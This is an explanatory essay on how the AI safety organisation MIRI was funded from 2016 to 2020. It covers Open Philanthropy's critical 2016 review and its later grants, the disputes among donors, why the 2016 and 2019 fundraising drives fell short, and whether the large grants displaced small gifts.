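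Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers were Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. Two of them read each paper, and Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. MIRI asked Open Philanthropy to keep one result, logical induction, confidential, so only Christiano and Dewey assessed it, after seeing a presentation. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand how MIRI's research could make AI safer.

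The advisers knew the subject well, but they also had their own approach to it. That year all four co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which listed problems that researchers could study using ordinary machine learning. Open Philanthropy had also narrowed the choice of papers by asking for work by newer staff. It wanted to know what the next recruit would add and to avoid older papers on which Christiano might have collaborated.

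Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made fairly little progress on agent foundations. It also thought, more tentatively, that this research could do little to reduce the danger from AI compared with other work it might fund. The advisers agreed strongly that the research was unlikely to help if, within 20 years, deep learning produced AI powerful enough to transform society. Most reviewers found the papers unimpressive, though not trivial. The exception was Fallenstein and Kumar's paper, which its reviewer thought few computer scientists could have written. Open Philanthropy compared the whole output to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years.

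Because of these doubts, Open Philanthropy decided against giving $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more researchers. It gave $500,000 in August 2016 instead, for reasons that had little to do with the papers:

- It might have misjudged the research. Christiano had thought about the subject longest and tended to be the most optimistic of the advisers.
- MIRI had written in depth about the problem of aligning AI with human values as early as 2001, when very few others had.
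- MIRI had helped to start other useful projects, including CFAR, and might do something valuable again that nobody could foresee.
- Its senior staff had spent a great deal of time on the review.

Open Philanthropy also believed that MIRI's undiplomatic writing had often made mainstream researchers more dismissive of AI risk, or afraid to work on it in case people associated them with MIRI.

Open Philanthropy thought one could argue for any sum from nothing to $1.5 million a year. It chose $500,000 because that best signalled its attitude, and it expected to give strong academic groups about the same amount. Donors could therefore overestimate its opinion of the research if they saw only the size of the grant, or underestimate its opinion of MIRI if they read only its verdict on the papers.

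### Lewis and Soares

Gregory Lewis, a doctor active in effective altruism, called parts of the review "fairly damning" in the comments on MIRI's 2016 appeal on the EA Forum. He could accept that the research might turn out to be irrelevant, since nobody knew which approach would work, but he was more worried that it was not very good. He thought the comparison with a graduate student was harsh, because MIRI had sent only a selection of its work. But he thought an organisation spending $2 million a year should have had more to show in papers, academic esteem or interest from industry.

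Soares replied that two of the papers were indeed easy, and that one of the proofs had taken less than a week, but that the impressive part was working out what to prove. Garrabrant had started from the failures of Hutter's AIXI and identified two abilities that it might be missing. One is to respect logical relations, so that if one statement implies another, the second is considered at least as probable as the first. The other is to learn from patterns, such as the fact that about a tenth of the known digits of pi are sevens. The obvious way of achieving either ability ruled out the other. The two papers showed that each was possible separately. Recognising the conflict was one of the key steps toward logical induction, which has both abilities.

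Soares had also warned Open Philanthropy that he saw only an 8 percent chance that outside reviewers would consider one of these papers good, and a 20 percent chance for the other. He meant that the papers were weak evidence about MIRI's work, whoever read them. By his account, Open Philanthropy thought he was talking only about the outside reviewers, and gave significant weight to its own advisers' opinions of them. MIRI had few other papers to offer, because it had released only ten on its main research agendas between January 2015 and March 2016. It offered one that had gone to a leading conference, but Open Philanthropy left it out because it did not meet other criteria.

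Soares blamed himself for the trouble communicating with Dewey. When Dewey asked which failure in an advanced AI each line of research would prevent, Soares tried to answer directly, although MIRI mostly did not choose its research that way. Partway through their exchange, Dewey wrote up what he had understood so far, and Soares discovered how many of the ideas he had failed to convey.

Lewis found this more worrying than the review. Dewey and Christiano had both worked with MIRI before, and he struggled to imagine a fairer hearing. If MIRI could not convince someone like Dewey, he saw little hope that it could convince the rest of the field. He wrote that blaming a lack of understanding made MIRI seem "more like a mystical tradition than a research group". Soares accepted that a cautious donor was right to wait for clearer results.

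Poor communication explains Dewey's doubts about the purpose of the research better than it explains the reviewers' low opinion of the mathematics, which they could read for themselves. Soares also had an answer to the reviewers, which was that a finished proof does not show how hard it was to find the right question. But donors could not check this answer without relying on MIRI again. Lewis instead chose a test that outsiders could observe. He bet Carl Shulman, a researcher who has written widely on AI risk, $1,000 at even odds on whether Open Philanthropy's next review would judge MIRI's research more favourably. The loser would give the money to a charity chosen by the winner.

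### Donors who disagreed with the review

Other people read the same review and decided to give. In *Why I'm donating to MIRI this year*, Owen Cotton-Barratt (2016), a mathematician at Oxford, explained why he was supporting MIRI for the first time. He called the review's verdict on MIRI's progress "quite unfair". He could believe that the papers were as good as the work of some of Oxford's most talented doctoral students, but the review seemed to imply a much lower standard. He also thought it was harder to lay the foundations of a new field than to fill in the details of an old one.

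He was not convinced that MIRI's research, or anyone else's, was what AI safety needed. Other groups were by then growing fast and needed people more than money. MIRI had people it wanted to hire and had just missed its funding target, so he expected a donation to make more difference there. He guessed that this difference alone could favour MIRI by a factor of 5 to 20 for someone giving money instead of labour.

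Cotton-Barratt's experience partly supported Soares's account of the review. MIRI's staff had repeatedly failed to explain to him why decision theory mattered for AI safety, then succeeded more than a year later. In the comments, Anna Salamon argued that good work in a young field can take years to become clear, and that researchers who need to satisfy funders may avoid their most promising ideas. Cotton-Barratt partly agreed, but suspected that MIRI still put too little effort into explaining its foundations. Muehlhauser, who had left MIRI for Open Philanthropy and had no part in its decision, wrote that he had also donated, for very similar reasons.

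In December the investigators, Dewey and Beckstead, nonetheless named MIRI as one of ten "reasonably strong options" for individual donors deciding where to give, according to a comment on MIRI's appeal.

In 2016 Ben Hoskin, who has a background in investment and writes online as Larks, began a yearly review that compared what each AI safety organisation had produced with what it had spent. He criticised Open Philanthropy for assessing MIRI without comparing it to any other charity, and for the close personal ties it had disclosed. He also questioned its focus on newer staff, because productive recruits can hide a decline among longer-serving staff.

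Hoskin found "Logical Induction" very impressive. His short list of the year's most valuable work included it, another MIRI paper and a third that MIRI had partly produced. He was more confident that research at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute would be useful, since it addressed the problem more directly. If developers could build advanced AI just by adding layers to a neural network, he wrote, MIRI's plan might not work. But he believed that nobody else would do MIRI's research if MIRI stopped. He decided to donate to both, giving somewhat more to MIRI, and published the decision in a simple cipher so that readers could make up their own minds first.

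These reviewers disagreed even on what MIRI should change. Open Philanthropy hoped that MIRI's new work on machine learning might prove more valuable than its older research. Hoskin thought the new work might be a mistake, because mainstream researchers were better placed to do it.

### Why the 2016 drive fell short

With four days left, the 2016 drive had raised about $384,000. Soares told Lewis that this was perhaps 35 to 60 percent of what past drives had led MIRI to expect, which implies an expected total of roughly $640,000 to $1.1 million. He was comparing a single autumn drive with both drives from each earlier year. Donors gave another $205,000 in the last four days, and the final total was only 7 percent below the summer 2015 drive's.

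MIRI mainly blamed the shortfall on holding the fundraiser in autumn. Soares was also concerned that donors expected Open Philanthropy to meet MIRI's funding needs, or thought Open Philanthropy wanted like-minded donors to give less. Lewis suggested that the critical review had made enthusiasts less keen on MIRI, or led them to give to other AI safety groups instead.

MIRI's income from everyone except Open Philanthropy allows a rough test.

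| Date in 2016 | Income so far, without the $500,000 grant |
|---|---|
| 27 October | About $1.02 million |
| 11 November | $1.23 million |
| 31 December | About $1.79 million |

Before the grant, MIRI had expected to raise $1.6 million to $2 million that year. If donors had given a dollar less for every dollar of the grant, they would have given $1.1 million to $1.5 million. In late October that still looked possible, but the gap had closed by 22 December, and MIRI finished the year almost exactly in the middle of its original range. Preliminary figures from its donor database were also weak evidence that people who usually gave in winter were holding back. The autumn date therefore best explains most of the shortfall.

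The test would not detect a smaller effect. Blake Borgeson's $300,000 was a large part of the year's income, and without it the total would have been just under $1.5 million, below the range. If MIRI had not counted on that gift, the grant or the review could have cost it a few hundred thousand dollars without the loss being visible in the total. When the drive opened, Soares had already noticed that a few regular donors were giving less than usual, though he did not say why. The shortfall also prompted some donations, such as Cotton-Barratt's, so some December donors may have been replacing others who had lost interest.

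### The larger grant and the bet

Open Philanthropy had planned to reassess MIRI in depth after two years. Instead, in October 2017, it awarded MIRI $3.75 million over three years, two and a half times as much per year as before. It explained that a machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation had written a very positive review of logical induction. Until then, it had found nobody of that standing who was as excited about MIRI's technical work. It had also made more grants in AI safety by then, so it worried less that a large grant would look like a special endorsement.

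Its advisers' views, taken together, still left it sceptical of the research's value, but it had become more confident that the research had a real chance of being extremely valuable.

Lewis therefore lost his bet. Shulman asked him to send the $1,000 to MIRI, and Lewis conceded that MIRI was doing better than he had thought. But the bet was about Open Philanthropy's opinion, which had changed largely because of one person's assessment of a single result that none of the academic reviewers had seen in 2016.

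One good review can still be strong evidence if good reviews are rare. Suppose that sound research of this kind impresses one expert in five and worthless research impresses one in fifty. A donor who initially thought the research equally likely to be sound or worthless would put the chance that it was sound at about 45 percent after one poor review, or about 91 percent after one good review. That would justify MIRI's view that the poor reviews of 2016 meant little. The good review would count for less if Open Philanthropy had asked many experts before finding one who was impressed.

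According to MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017), the grant's $1.25 million a year was half of a conservative estimate of what MIRI could usefully spend, and MIRI had to be able to raise the other half from other donors. Open Philanthropy usually avoided providing more than half of an organisation's money so that the organisation would not depend on it too heavily.

In 2019 Open Philanthropy added $2,652,500 over two years, through a committee that handled its grants to organisations in effective altruism. Open Philanthropy's view of the arguments for and against supporting MIRI had changed little. If it spread both grants evenly over their terms, they came to about $2.6 million a year, or 43 percent of what MIRI spent in 2019.

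### Why the 2019 drive fell short

MIRI suggested eight possible causes for missing its $1 million target in 2019, including its own secrecy and bad luck, but did not know how much each had mattered.

The $1 million target was ambitious. Only the 2017 drive had raised that much, and a repeat of the 2018 total would have left MIRI $48,000 short. Matching money had also shrunk to about $108,000, assuming employers gave as much as in 2018. To reach the target, donors would have had to give around $890,000 of their own money, about 50% more than the year before, but they gave about $493,000.

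The decline in matching money accounted for about 70 percent of the fall from 2018. The rest was a drop of roughly $107,000 in donors' own gifts, which other causes would have to explain. MIRI suggested that having fewer matches also put off donors who cared about leverage.

Low coin prices can account for at most a third of this drop, because donors had given only about $36,000 in cryptocurrency in 2018, not counting matches.

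Chance could explain much of the drop from 2017 to 2019. MIRI noted that one to four large donors strongly affect the total each year, and that many of them give only once or occasionally. In 2019 it received no gift over $100,000 and only two over $50,000. In 2017, Buterin and Calderon had given $1.13 million between them, which is 59 percent of the difference between the two drives. With one more gift of $400,000, the 2019 drive would have passed its target.

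Two of the suggested causes concern the timing of donations. The US tax law that took effect in 2018 gave many people a reason to donate before the change, or to combine several years' gifts into one afterwards. But the law applied during both the 2018 and 2019 drives, so it explains a fall between them only if donors had bunched their gifts into 2018. MIRI had also tended to advise supporters to give sooner, and thought that some had given in 2017 and 2018 what they would otherwise have given later. If so, giving should have recovered once those donors had money to spare again, but MIRI cancelled its 2020 drive, so nobody could see whether it did.

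Some supporters may have thought that MIRI no longer needed them as much. The lowest target in 2016 was about 36 percent of the next year's expected spending, while the 2019 target was about 15 percent. MIRI said after the drive that it could still pursue most of its plans for growth. Other supporters had stopped earning to give and taken jobs working directly on problems they cared about, as the careers charity 80,000 Hours increasingly recommended. MIRI gave no figures for either group. It was recruiting programmers, so some of its lost donors may have gone to work for MIRI or its allies.

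Secrecy is the cause with the most direct testimony. Several donors told MIRI that they disagreed with its nondisclosure policy or felt unable to evaluate the organization without more published research. MIRI observed that Hoskin's annual review of alignment research had made both points prominently. His change of mind since 2016 shows how the policy could lose MIRI a committed supporter.

Hoskin saw good reasons for secrecy, since some discoveries could be dangerous and he did not want researchers to publish them just to attract money. But he didn't think donors could fund people merely because they said they were doing good work. MIRI might have been hiding important results or had nothing worth publishing. He thought its researchers were probably sincere, but many talented, reclusive teams had spent years on pointless work. He gave little weight to MIRI's own report that progress had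 been slow, since such reports depend mainly on how optimistic an organisation is or how eager it is to sell itself.

He still thought highly of some of the public work and called "Risks from Learned Optimization" excellent. But after donating to MIRI for many years, he wrote that he could not do so "in good faith" in 2019 because it disclosed so little, and added that its budget was already quite large. He chose to support several other groups instead, including Stuart Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley.

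Some readers objected. One, whose research MIRI funded, argued that a donor can judge an organisation by what it publishes and treat its private work as an overhead, just as one can judge a charity by its results without objecting to its overheads. Another pointed out that few outsiders had checked MIRI's research when it was open. This reader had wasted much effort on the early papers and was content to wait for a clear explanation, but wanted MIRI to publish at least a few results in the meantime.

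The policy was only weeks old when the 2018 drive began. By December 2019 donors had gone a year with little new work to judge, so secrecy, unlike the tax law, could have reduced their giving between the two drives. Still, donors' own gifts fell by about $107,000 in total, and the loss of one or two large donors for any reason would have been enough to cause that.

### Did grants replace small gifts?

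Open Philanthropy usually provides no more than half of an organisation's money, which could either encourage other donors or make their gifts redundant. Suppose MIRI can use $2.5 million a year, and Open Philanthropy is willing to fill any remaining gap, up to half of the total.

| Other donors give | Open Philanthropy gives | Total | Effect of another $100,000 from donors |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $1 million | $2 million | Open Philanthropy can add $100,000 more |
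| $1.5 million | $1 million | $2.5 million | Open Philanthropy can give $100,000 less |

In the first case, the rule works like a one-to-one match. In the second, an extra gift to MIRI in effect goes to whatever Open Philanthropy funds instead. Hoskin objected that the practice at best forced charities to spend money finding other donors and forced donors to repeat research Open Philanthropy had already done. At worst, he said, it left good projects without funding.

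MIRI's grants were less responsive to other donations than this, because Open Philanthropy fixed the amounts for two or three years at a time. In 2018 MIRI raised about $3.7 million from other sources, more than twice what Open Philanthropy gave, so the limit of one half did not constrain the grant. A small donation that year did not unlock more money from Open Philanthropy or visibly replace any of it. The limit no longer held in 2020, when Open Philanthropy made its largest grant to MIRI and provided well over half of MIRI's income up to November.

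Donation totals do not show that the grants drove away other donations. MIRI received about $1.6 million in 2015, before Open Philanthropy's first grant. Other sources provided about $1.8 million in 2016 and $4.4 million in 2017, as the grants grew. But most of the 2017 money was cryptocurrency, and the rest was about the same as in 2016. The grants may have reassured some donors and led others to give elsewhere, in roughly equal amounts, or they may have had no effect.

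The totals are not enough to tell these possibilities apart. Logical induction helped persuade Open Philanthropy to give more and may have persuaded other donors too, so their gifts could have risen together without either causing the other. Other donors' giving could also have influenced Open Philanthropy's, since it considered what MIRI could raise elsewhere before it set the 2017 grant. Gifts from other institutions make the cause even harder to identify. Hoskin reported that the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative gave MIRI $600,000 in the year to November 2019, about as much as the 2019 fundraiser raised.

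Changes in small gifts are especially hard to detect in such figures. In the December 2017 drive, donors who gave less than $500 each contributed at most about 2 percent of MIRI's income for the year. If Open Philanthropy's grants had persuaded half of those donors to stop giving, the year's total would have fallen by about 1 percent. MIRI's donor records could show how many people gave less after each grant, but not how many would have given less anyway. To estimate that, MIRI would have needed to compare its donors with similar donors who had not heard about the grants, who would have been hard to find because Open Philanthropy and MIRI had announced every grant publicly.
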